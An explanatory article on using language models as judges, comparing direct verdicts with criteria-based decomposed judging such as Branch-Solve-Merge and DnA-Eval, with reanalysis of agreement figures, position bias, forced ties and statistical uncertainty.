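# Judging language model responses by generated criteria: separate scoring and merging compared with direct judging

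## How language models judge responses and how their judgements are checked

A language model can grade the output of another language model, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). Developers use it to compare systems and to give models feedback in training. The judge receives a user's request with one or more responses and returns a score or a verdict.

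A language model can judge a response in one step or in several. In direct judging, a single prompt asks for the overall verdict. In decomposed judging, the model scores the response on each criterion in a list and merges the scores. Teachers can similarly give an essay one overall grade or add up marks from a scheme. Decomposed judging does not necessarily agree better with people's verdicts, even though it sounds more careful.

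### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A program can check a multiple-choice answer or run code against tests, but it cannot check a travel article. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that older automatic measures also fail here in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that did most to popularise using language models as judges. Those measures score a response's similarity to a reference answer, and two good travel articles may have little wording in common.

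People can judge such answers, but they cost more than model judges. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a seven-language test of judges, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues paid annotators 25 dollars an hour. Each pair of responses took 12 minutes on average, so it cost about five dollars. The annotators also wrote out their reasons on five criteria, which takes longer than just voting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) puts the cost of a model's verdict at between 0.1 and 1.5 cents in two typical set-ups.

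Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench to test whether language models' verdicts match people's. It has 80 questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. Six models answered all of them. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. An early comparison of direct and decomposed judging, also from 2023, used this dataset.

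### Direct judging

One MT-Bench question is a request for a blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii. Suppose two models each write a post. In pairwise judging, a judge model reads the request and both posts, then picks the better post or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues use a standard prompt in which they instruct the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also instruct it to ignore the order and length of the posts and the names of the assistants. The judge writes a short comparison, then gives its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. This is direct judging because the judge does not score the six qualities separately.

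In pointwise judging, the judge sees one post at a time and rates it, in this case from 1 to 10. This suits large comparisons, since ten systems make 45 pairs but only ten sets of responses to rate. It is also coarser than comparing pairs, because two posts that both score 8 tie even when most readers would prefer one of them.

Judges can use either format with or without written reasoning. The simplest judge in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, states only which response it prefers. Others first write an analysis, or answer the question themselves before they look at the responses. This helped considerably on maths in a small test by Zheng and colleagues, where GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt but in only 6 of 20 when it had to solve the problem first. The benefit was less consistent in other tests. Soumik tried step-by-step analysis with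 five judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points but brought no significant gain for the other four. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges and found that written reasons did not consistently raise agreement.

### Decomposed judging

Decomposed judging takes three steps. Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, described an early version in which the model writes its own criteria for each question.

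The first step is to obtain criteria. A person can write one list for all requests, or a model can write a new list for each. For the Hawaii post, a model might propose relevance, cultural experiences, must-see sights, lively style and clarity. In the second step, the judge scores the responses on each criterion, either on a scale such as 1 to 5 or with a yes or no. It may score one criterion per call or all of them at once. The third step merges the scores into a verdict.

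Suppose post A is long and lively and full of beaches, with little on Hawaiian culture, while post B is shorter and plainer and describes a feast and a visit to a royal palace. The judge might give these (invented) scores:

| Criterion | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 4 |
| Cultural experiences | 2 | 5 |
| Must-see sights | 5 | 3 |
| Lively style | 5 | 3 |
| Clarity | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 20 | 19 |

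The plain sum makes A the winner. If cultural experiences count double, B wins by 24 to 22, although no score has changed. So the merging rule can decide the verdict on its own, and there are many rules to choose from: a sum, a weighted sum, a formula fitted to human votes, or another prompt in which the model reads the scores and decides. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of judging, use a weighted sum divided by the total weight. For yes/no criteria with positive weights it is

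score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where w is a criterion's weight and v is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A response that meets criteria of weight 3 and 1 but misses one of weight 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Rao and Callison-Burch give two main reasons why the extra work of separate scoring may help. When a judge considers several qualities at once, a strong impression of one can affect its judgement of the others, which psychologists call a halo effect, and separate scoring should limit this. Separate scores also show where a response failed, which a single score cannot do, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also notes. But the list of criteria may leave out what readers care about most, and a sum of scores cannot reflect that one bad flaw ruins an otherwise good answer.

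### The order swap

A judge shows position bias when swapping the order of the two responses changes its verdict. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two answers to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and Claude v1 on only 24%. This was a hard test because the answers were sometimes too similar for people to tell apart.

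The usual remedy is the order swap, in which the judge compares the pair twice, the second time in reverse order. A response wins only if the judge picks it both times, and otherwise the result is a tie. If a judge always picks whichever Hawaii post comes first, A wins one round and B wins the other, so they tie. The swap doubles the number of calls. It also converts the bias into ties rather than removing it, which matters for the agreement figures below.

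Newer judges are less affected by the order of the responses, though the effect varies between models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with the responses in both orders, and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. This measure can hide reversals that cancel out, so the share of pairs on which the verdict changes is more informative. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, compared 4,000 pairs of responses in both orders and were consistent on 78.5% to 89.4% of them. Judges can be much less consistent on long responses. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both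 orders, and therefore a different response each time, on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of comparisons on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Researchers either count a tie as a third verdict, in which case a random judge scores 33%, or drop tied comparisons, in which case it scores 50%. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties and 85% without. Two people agreed with each other 63% and 81% of the time, so perfect agreement is not a sensible target for a judge.

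Leaving out ties favours a judge whose verdicts often end in them. Zheng and colleagues also tested judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Without ties, Claude matched 84% of the votes and GPT-4 matched 87%. With ties, the figures were 53% and 64%. Claude's verdicts ended in ties far more often, so its 84% was based on 1,475 comparisons, against 1,944 for GPT-4. A judging method that only breaks more ties can therefore change one figure without changing the other.

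Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each side picks each option. Suppose people prefer response A in 60 of 100 comparisons and B in 40, while a judge picks A in 70 and B in 30, and the two agree on 80. By chance, both would pick A in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases and both would pick B in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so pₑ is 0.54. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. A judge that always answered "A" would agree with these people 60% of the time and have a kappa of exactly 0. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than wide ones.

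Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, but the two figures appear to cover different sets of pairs. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa appears to count them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, which cannot explain the whole gap because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 with a chance level of one third. At that chance level, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues had found for GPT-4 with ties included.

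Rank correlation is the natural measure when the aim is to rank systems or responses, as it often is. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so if the judge and people order 34 of them alike and 2 oppositely, tau is 32/36, or 0.89. If they order only 30 alike, it is 0.67. Spearman's rho has the same range but compares positions in the two rankings, so one item far from its place lowers it more than several items that are each off by one.

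A judge can do badly on single verdicts but still rank systems well. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts had a kappa of only 0.27 against the votes of Arena users, but its ranking of nine systems had a tau of 0.89. Each vote came from a single user, and much of the noise in these votes averages out over a hundred pairs. Averaging does not always produce a good ranking, though, as GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17.

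### Length bias and self-preference

A judge has length bias if it prefers longer responses when people do not. Longer answers are often better, so a judge's preferences have to be compared with people's. Saha and colleagues count how often people preferred the shorter response and the judge did not. Mikhailov and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that ten of their twelve judges favoured longer responses more often than the annotators did.

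Other studies measure length bias differently. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between responses with the verdict, without reference to human votes, and found almost no relation for any of their 21 judges. Soumik used pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version by 0.44, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. These results do not contradict each other, but a claim that a method "reduces length bias" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

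Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour responses from its own model or model family. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve their high marks. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore use separate "gold" judgements as a stand-in for true quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares judges with each other. Eight models ranked each other's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. It is still unclear how much of the reported effect is real. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues identified a confound in the usual tests and estimate that addressing it could cut measurement error by 89.6%.

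### What a fair comparison holds equal

If a decomposed judge agrees with people more than a direct judge does, the cause may be the criteria, the separate scoring or the merging rule. It may also be some other difference between the two judges, so a fair comparison has to keep everything else the same.

Decomposed and direct judges differ most obviously in how many model calls they make. With five criteria, one criterion per call and an order swap, a decomposed judge makes ten scoring calls plus one to write the criteria, while a direct judge makes two. Extra calls can help simply by averaging out random errors. The standard control is self-consistency, in which the direct judge answers the same question as many times as the decomposed judge makes calls, and the majority verdict is used. The amount of computation within each call also matters, because many models now reason at length before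 they answer. Norman and colleagues switched this built-in reasoning off, so their figures may be lower or higher than the same judges would achieve in ordinary use.

A rubric, meaning a full set of criteria, usually contains far more guidance than a one-paragraph direct prompt, and that guidance might help just as much if the judge read all of it and gave a single verdict. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) controls for this by giving the direct judge matched instructions, and also counts the tokens (the word fragments that models process) that each judge uses. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also identifies prompt complexity and the merging rule as factors that make such comparisons harder to interpret.

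Some decomposed judges also learn from human labels, for instance by fitting the weights of the criteria to past votes, which gives them information about those voters' tastes. Any improvement over a direct judge can be attributed to the criteria only if the direct judge gets the same labels, perhaps as worked examples in its prompt.

The judging format can also affect how often a judge agrees with people. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, with ties included, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time as a pairwise direct judge and 60% as a pointwise direct judge. A study comparing a pairwise decomposed judge with a pointwise direct one could therefore find a gap of that size even if the criteria made no difference.

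## Branch-Solve-Merge: criteria written for each question

Saha and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and Meta developed Branch-Solve-Merge in 2023 and presented it at the language processing conference NAACL in 2024. The method splits a task into parts that a model can do separately. To judge two responses to a question, the model writes its own criteria for that question, scores both responses on each criterion in a separate call, and adds up the scores. The researchers reported that this raised agreement with people by up to 26%.

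The judges in the experiment, such as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and the original GPT-4, are long out of date. The design is still worth studying because two of its baselines help separate the possible causes of the gain. One uses generated criteria without separate scoring, and the other uses extra calls without any criteria. On writing questions, the extra calls alone produced most of the gain.

### The three steps

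The branch prompt shows the judge the question but not the responses. It asks for a plan of up to five factors, such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, with a short description of how to assess each. Because the judge has not seen the responses, it cannot choose criteria to suit one of them or add a criterion for a flaw that nobody would foresee, such as a post about Hawaii turning into an advertisement halfway through.

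Saha and colleagues used the same branch prompt for every kind of question. The judge's most common criteria were clarity, relevance, creativity and accuracy for writing questions, and efficiency, completeness, accuracy and correctness for coding questions. Saha and colleagues report almost no overlap between the two sets of names, although accuracy and completeness are among the most common in both. The standard direct prompt for MT-Bench also names relevance, creativity and accuracy, so the names add little to what a direct judge already had. The descriptions were more specific. For the Hawaii post, the judge was to check relevance partly by looking for must-see attractions.

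The solve prompt contains the question, both responses, one criterion and the instruction to "evaluate only based on the criterion specified and none other". The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 and explains its scores. Each criterion gets its own call, so the judge does not see its scores on the other criteria.

The merge step adds up each response's scores, and the higher total wins. The procedure then runs again with the responses in reverse order. In the invented example above, post A beat post B by 20 to 19. If the judge gave A one point less and B one point more in the second run, B would win that run by 20 to 19 and the final verdict would be a tie.

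Saha and colleagues also describe a merge prompt, in which the model reads all the scores and explanations and decides how to combine them. They found that simply summing the scores worked well and did so for all their reported results, so those results cannot show whether another merging rule would do better. The sum gives every criterion equal weight, whereas in the later DnA-Eval scheme the model assigns the weights.

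With five criteria, the published procedure makes 12 calls for each pair of responses, because it writes the criteria again for each order of the two responses. For 300 pairs, that is 3,600 calls, compared with 600 for a direct judge.

### The test on writing questions

Each MT-Bench category has ten questions, each with one follow-up. The six models' answers to each question or follow-up make 15 pairs, which gives 300 pairs per category. Most of the people who voted had expertise in the question's topic, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). Saha and colleagues count each vote separately in their main results, so if two of three people prefer response A, a judge that picks A scores two thirds on that pair.

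The Branch-Solve-Merge paper compares its method with four other ways of using the same judge. Two are forms of direct judging, in which the judge either names the better response or gives each response one overall score. In Plan-and-Solve, the judge writes criteria the same way but applies all of them in a single call. In self-consistency, the judge answers the direct question as many times as Branch-Solve-Merge has criteria. All five methods use the order swap.

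Saha and colleagues measure position bias using "inconsistent pairs", which are pairs of responses whose verdict changed when their order changed. The results for LLaMA-2-70B on writing were as follows.

| Method | Agreement, all | First questions | Follow-ups | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 51.7% |
| Direct scores | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 30.0% |
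| Plan-and-Solve | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 43.0% |
| Self-consistency | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 35.7% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 17.3% |

Plan-and-Solve provides the best evidence of what the criteria contribute by themselves, and overall they did not improve agreement, which fell by 10 points on first questions and rose by 9 on follow-ups. Follow-ups often contain an explicit instruction, such as to start every sentence with the letter A, and writing criteria may have helped the judge account for it. The model's first criterion for one follow-up was "Adherence to Instructions". The loss on first questions is harder to explain, but perhaps LLaMA-2-70B could not handle five criteria at once. If so, the result may not carry over to stronger models. Later experiments compare separate and joint scoring with newer judges.

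Self-consistency uses no criteria, yet it gained 9 of the 12 points that separate the direct verdict from Branch-Solve-Merge. Saha and colleagues emphasise the remaining 3 points because the two methods use similar amounts of computation (10 calls against 12). They conclude that solving different sub-problems works better than solving the same problem several times.

Self-consistency takes a majority of verdicts, while Branch-Solve-Merge adds up scores, which also record how much better one response is. The form of the answer clearly mattered to this judge, since asking for two scores instead of a verdict cut the inconsistent pairs from 51.7% to 30.0% without any extra calls. A closer control would be to ask the judge for overall scores five times and add them up. Without that control, some of the 3 points could be due to summing scores rather than to the criteria.

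Branch-Solve-Merge also did not test a fixed list of criteria. A judge that scored clarity, relevance, creativity and accuracy separately for every writing question might have done as well as one that wrote a new list each time.

### Other categories and other judges

The 26% in the headline refers to STEM questions, where LLaMA-2-70B's agreement rose by 26 percentage points, from 0.46 to 0.72. This was the largest gain in any category. The table shows the five categories in which the judge had no reference answer, with GPT-4's direct verdicts for comparison.

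| Category | LLaMA-2-70B, direct | LLaMA-2-70B, Branch-Solve-Merge | GPT-4, direct | LLaMA-2-70B's inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 29.7% to 11.0% |
| Writing | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 51.7% to 17.3% |
| Extraction | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 70.7% to 31.3% |
| Humanities | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 59.0% to 18.0% |
| STEM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 59.3% to 10.3% |

The extraction figure of 0.55 looks like a mistake. Agreement was 0.55 on first questions and 0.44 on follow-ups, which would average about 0.50.

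For coding, reasoning and maths, Saha and colleagues gave both the direct judge and Branch-Solve-Merge an answer written by GPT-4. Compared with the direct judge, Branch-Solve-Merge raised agreement from 0.47 to 0.61 on coding, from 0.47 to 0.57 on reasoning and from 0.52 to 0.64 on maths. Without the GPT-4 answer, it raised agreement only from 0.46 to 0.48 on 100 reasoning pairs.

The abstract also states that the method lets LLaMA-2 match or outperform GPT-4 in most domains, but by overall agreement it did so in three of the eight categories (STEM, coding and maths). More importantly, the paper reports self-consistency results only for writing. The STEM gain is therefore measured against two direct calls, and these figures don't show how much of it ten direct calls would have achieved.

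Agreement on writing rose less for the other judges. LLaMA-2-7B went from 0.39 to 0.41, Vicuna-33B, an open chat model, from 0.51 to 0.56, and GPT-4 from 0.59 to 0.62. On the writing pairs that included one of GPT-4's own answers, its agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.54. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign of less self-preference, but GPT-4 gained the same amount on writing as a whole, so the rise may just reflect slightly better judging.

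### How certain is a gain of 3 points?

On 300 pairs, the 3-point gain over self-consistency amounts to nine pairs. The standard error of a single agreement figure is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.55 × 0.45/300) = 0.029,

or 2.9 points. This treats every pair as having one human vote. In fact, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report between zero and five votes per pair, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

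The error of the difference between two judges depends on how often they are right about the same pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' results on individual pairs. Saha and colleagues do not report it. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to 8.6 points. The data would then be compatible with no gain at all.

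The correlation would have to be about 0.86 for the gain to be significant at the 5% level. One judge would then be right and the other wrong on only about 21 pairs, with Branch-Solve-Merge right on 15 and self-consistency on 6. So few differences are unlikely, because self-consistency gave inconsistent verdicts on 107 pairs and Branch-Solve-Merge on 52, which means at least 55 pairs ended as forced ties under one method but not the other.

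The calculation also assumes that the 300 pairs are independent, but they come from only ten writing questions and their follow-ups. If a judge misunderstands what a question asks for, it may get many of that question's 30 pairs wrong. Miller shows that ignoring such clusters can make results look much more precise than they are. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Here, even a correlation of 0.05 between pairs from the same question would raise the standard error from 2.9 points to about 4.5.

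The larger gains remain after this correction. The 12-point gain over the direct verdict on writing is still more than two and a half standard errors, and the 26-point gain on STEM is far larger than chance would explain. But the size of the writing gain depends on how the votes are counted. When Saha and colleagues used the majority vote for each pair instead of individual votes, LLaMA-2-70B's agreement rose from 0.48 to 0.53, a gain of 5 points rather than 12. Nearly all of that gain came from follow-up questions, and first questions improved by only one point.

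A larger test is needed to settle the comparison with self-consistency, and repeated runs of each judge would also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a coding benchmark with 164 questions. Comparing two models question by question leaves a standard error of about 4 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2.

### Fewer forced ties

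LLaMA-2-70B's direct verdicts on 155 of the 300 writing pairs were inconsistent when the order of the responses was swapped, and these counted as ties. People rarely called ties, partly because Zheng and colleagues had asked them to use the tie button sparingly. A method can therefore raise its agreement with people by producing fewer ties, even if it is no better at telling good responses from bad ones.

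Estimating the size of this effect requires knowing how often people called a tie. Zheng and colleagues' vote counts for first questions give a rough answer. They compared 721 pairs of votes in which two people had judged the same responses, and in 479 of these neither person called a tie. Given agreement rates of 63% with ties and 81% without, both people called a tie in about 66 pairs, and only one did in the remaining 176. Ties thus made up about 21% of the votes.

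A forced tie would then match a person's vote about 21% of the time. If the judge tossed a coin between A and B instead, it would match half of the other 79%, or about 39%. Replacing 100 forced ties with coin tosses would therefore add about 18 agreements. The table applies this to the reported results.

| Branch-Solve-Merge compared with | Fall in inconsistent pairs (points) | Gain expected from coin tosses (points) | Reported gain (points) |
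|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, LLaMA-2-70B, writing | 34.3 | 6.1 | 12 |
| Self-consistency, LLaMA-2-70B, writing | 18.3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Direct verdict, LLaMA-2-7B, writing | 14.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Direct verdict, Vicuna-33B, writing | 10.7 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Direct verdict, GPT-4, writing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Direct verdict, LLaMA-2-70B, STEM | 49.0 | 8.8 | 26 |

On these assumptions, coin tosses would account for all of the gain over self-consistency and about half of the gain over the direct verdict on writing. They would account for only a third of the gain on STEM, where the judge must have picked the better response in most of the pairs that were no longer ties. Almost none of GPT-4's gain comes from ties, but that gain is only 3 points and could be due to chance.

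The estimate is sensitive to the tie rate. People probably call more ties on the close pairs where a judge's verdict depends on the order, and if they call ties on a third of those pairs, a coin toss is no better than a forced tie. Forced ties can even help. In Soumik's test on MT-Bench, the order swap raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 points over a single call, although this gain did not survive a correction for multiple tests. That judge had almost no position bias, so its inconsistent pairs were presumably close calls. LLaMA-2-70B's inconsistent pairs can hardly all have been close calls, because they made up half of all pairs and the answers came from models as unequal as LLaMA-13B and GPT-4.

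Saha and colleagues do not report agreement with ties excluded, which would have shown how good the remaining verdicts were. It is therefore unclear whether Branch-Solve-Merge made LLaMA-2-70B more accurate at judging writing or mainly less likely to declare a tie.

The fall in length bias on writing questions, from 54.9% with the direct verdict to 39.1% with Branch-Solve-Merge, has a similar problem. Saha and colleagues suggest that length can affect at most one of the criteria when the judge scores them separately. But their measure also counts a tie as length bias when people preferred the shorter response, so fewer ties can lower the figure even if length influences the judge as much as before. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 133 cases, of which the judge got 73 wrong with the direct verdict, 64 with self-consistency and 52 with Branch-Solve-Merge.

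### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Fewer inconsistent verdicts are what one would expect from averaging several noisy scores. Suppose each score has a random error with variance s², and the errors of any two scores have correlation r. The average of k scores then has an error variance of

s²[r + (1 − r)/k].

The first part is the error that all the scores share, which more calls do not remove. The second part shrinks as k grows, because independent errors tend to cancel.

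Suppose post A is half a point better than post B, and each call measures this gap with a standard error of one point. A single call picks the wrong post 31% of the time. The average of five calls with independent errors has a variance of 0.2 and picks the wrong post 13% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6 and the average picks the wrong post 26% of the time. Even averaging an unlimited number of such calls would pick the wrong post 24% of the time.

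Fewer errors also mean fewer reversals when the order changes. If the errors in the two orders are independent, the single call gives different verdicts on 43% of such pairs, and the five independent calls on 23%. Part of what Saha and colleagues call position bias may therefore be noise. Averaging does not remove a constant preference for the first response. If the judge adds 0.3 points to whatever it reads first, the average also rises by 0.3.

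This is a possible reason why Branch-Solve-Merge might beat self-consistency. If the judge wrongly treats the royal palace in post B as nonexistent, it will probably make this mistake all five times it answers the same question. When it scores five criteria separately, the mistake should lower B's score for accuracy but not for style, so the errors may be less correlated. How much less depends on the judge, and a halo effect across the criteria would make the errors correlated again. Saha and colleagues did not measure these correlations.

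If the criteria are incomplete or do not deserve equal weight, decomposed judging replaces some random error with systematic error. This is because scores on five criteria estimate five different things, whereas five direct judgments all estimate overall quality.

The smaller experiments fit the averaging account. Saha and colleagues combined the two methods by having LLaMA-2-70B score each criterion five times and averaging the scores, which takes 50 scoring calls per pair. Agreement stayed at 0.55, and inconsistent pairs fell only from 17.3% to 15.3%. They conclude that the criteria were already so narrow that repeated scoring had little variance to remove. In terms of the formula, repeated scores on the same criterion share most of their errors.

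They also varied the maximum number of criteria on 100 writing pairs:

| Maximum number of criteria | Agreement | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 12% |

Saha and colleagues note that agreement was highest with four criteria. With 100 pairs, though, each agreement figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so there is no real evidence that any one number is best. The fall in inconsistent pairs from 22% to 12% is more suggestive, and averaging predicts a fall. A judge with only two criteria still did well. It would probably have done clearly worse if the main benefit came from a full account of what makes a good answer.

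The scoring scale made little difference either. On the same 100 pairs, a scale from 1 to 10 gave an agreement of 0.50 and 18% inconsistent pairs, compared with 0.52 and 12% for the scale from 1 to 5.

### What this means for stronger judges

If much of the benefit comes from averaging out noise, less noisy judges should gain less. GPT-4's results are consistent with this. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 17.3% of the writing pairs when it judged directly and 17.0% with Branch-Solve-Merge. Its agreement with majority votes rose from 0.59 to 0.63 on first questions and fell from 0.63 to 0.62 on follow-ups.

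Newer models still give inconsistent verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as judges on MT-Bench three times with identical prompts and settings. The most reliable, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On SummaC, a test in which judges decide whether a summary is faithful to its source, the majority verdict of three runs was more accurate than the average single run for all three models, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Switching off the randomness in the model's output made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than the average single run.

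So a decomposed judge built on a 2025 model could still beat a single direct call through averaging alone.

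## DnA-Eval: weighting the criteria and leaving the sum to a calculator

Branch-Solve-Merge gives every criterion equal weight, so clarity counts as much as accuracy even in a maths answer. In *DnA-Eval*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a judge that also decides how much each criterion should count. The name stands for decomposition and aggregation, and the idea comes from teachers' marking schemes. They presented the method at the COLING conference in January 2025 and reported improvements of up to 39.6% over direct judging.

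### How the method works

If a dataset's labellers worked from a fixed list of criteria, the model uses the same list. Otherwise it writes three criteria, each a short question about what a good response to the request would do. In a separate call, it gives each criterion a percentage weight. As in Branch-Solve-Merge, the model has not yet seen the responses.

The judge then scores both responses on one criterion per call, to limit the halo effect. An ordinary program multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The response with the higher total wins, and only exactly equal totals count as a tie.

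In one published example, the user asks the model to play Sheldon from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and give an opinion on hand dryers, without starting with a phrase like "As Sheldon". Response 2 starts with exactly those words. As a direct judge, GPT-4 still preferred it by 9 to 8. With DnA-Eval it gave these scores:

| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 7 | 8 |
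| Helpfulness | 20% | 8 | 7 |
| Relevance | 25% | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail | 10% | 7 | 8 |
| Creativity | 15% | 7 | 8 |
| Depth | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Plain sum | | 47 | 47 |
| Weighted sum | | 8.05 | 7.80 |

The weights decided this case, since a plain sum would have been a tie. They made no difference in the other published example, where GPT-4 compared two podcast scripts. As a direct judge it gave both scripts 9. With DnA-Eval it scored them equally on three criteria and gave one script an extra point for level of detail, so that script would win under any positive weights. (The published totals are 9.6 and 9.8, but the scores and weights beside them give 9.1 and 9.3.)

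### Results on four datasets

Two of the datasets, FairEval and MT-Bench, came with fixed criteria. FairEval has 80 questions, each answered by ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna-13B. Li and colleagues drew 400 pairs from the first-turn questions of MT-Bench. For the other two, LLMBar and InstruSum, the judge generated its own criteria. LLMBar's adversarial set has 319 pairs designed to mislead weaker judges about which response follows the instruction. InstruSum supplied 100 pairs of summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, written to specific requirements.

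The four judges all date from 2023. Li and colleagues compared DnA-Eval with a direct judge that gives each response an overall score, and with a chain-of-thought judge that writes an explanation before giving those scores. In a further test, the model merged the scores itself instead of leaving this to the calculator. The table shows percentage agreement with people on all pairs, including ties.

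| Dataset | Judge | Direct | Chain of thought | DnA-Eval | Scores merged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | GPT-3.5 | 29.8 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 30.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 75.5 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 29.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 33.9 |
| | Mistral 7B | 32.9 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 27.6 |
| InstruSum | GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 23.0 | 60.0 | 43.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 53.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
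| | Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-3.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| | GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 53.8 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 55.0 |
| | Mistral 7B | 53.8 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 53.3 |
| FairEval | GPT-3.5 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 56.3 | 51.3 |
| | GPT-4 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 46.3 | 43.8 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| | Mistral 7B | 52.5 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 50.0 |

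DnA-Eval beat the direct judge in 13 of the 16 comparisons, matched it in two and lost in one. The gains were largest on the two datasets where the judge wrote its own criteria, but these datasets also differ in other ways, so the criteria may not be the reason. On MT-Bench and FairEval the criteria came from the annotators' instructions, so any gain there must come from the separate scoring, the merging or the extra calls.

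For GPT-4, a chain-of-thought prompt achieved about 70% of DnA-Eval's gain on LLMBar, InstruSum and FairEval with a single call per pair, but it lost 6.5 points on MT-Bench. Mistral did better with chain of thought than with DnA-Eval on three of the four datasets. On LLMBar, the three weaker judges scored well below the 50% expected from random guessing with every method.

The full experiment took 899 calls per judge with direct judging and 5,375 with DnA-Eval, which raised the cost for GPT-4 from $14.77 to $51.36. Li and colleagues did not test self-consistency, which had produced most of Branch-Solve-Merge's gain on writing questions, so the extra calls might explain much of the gain here too. There were 899 pairs, so direct judging used only one order for each pair, and the experiment cannot show whether DnA-Eval reduces position bias.

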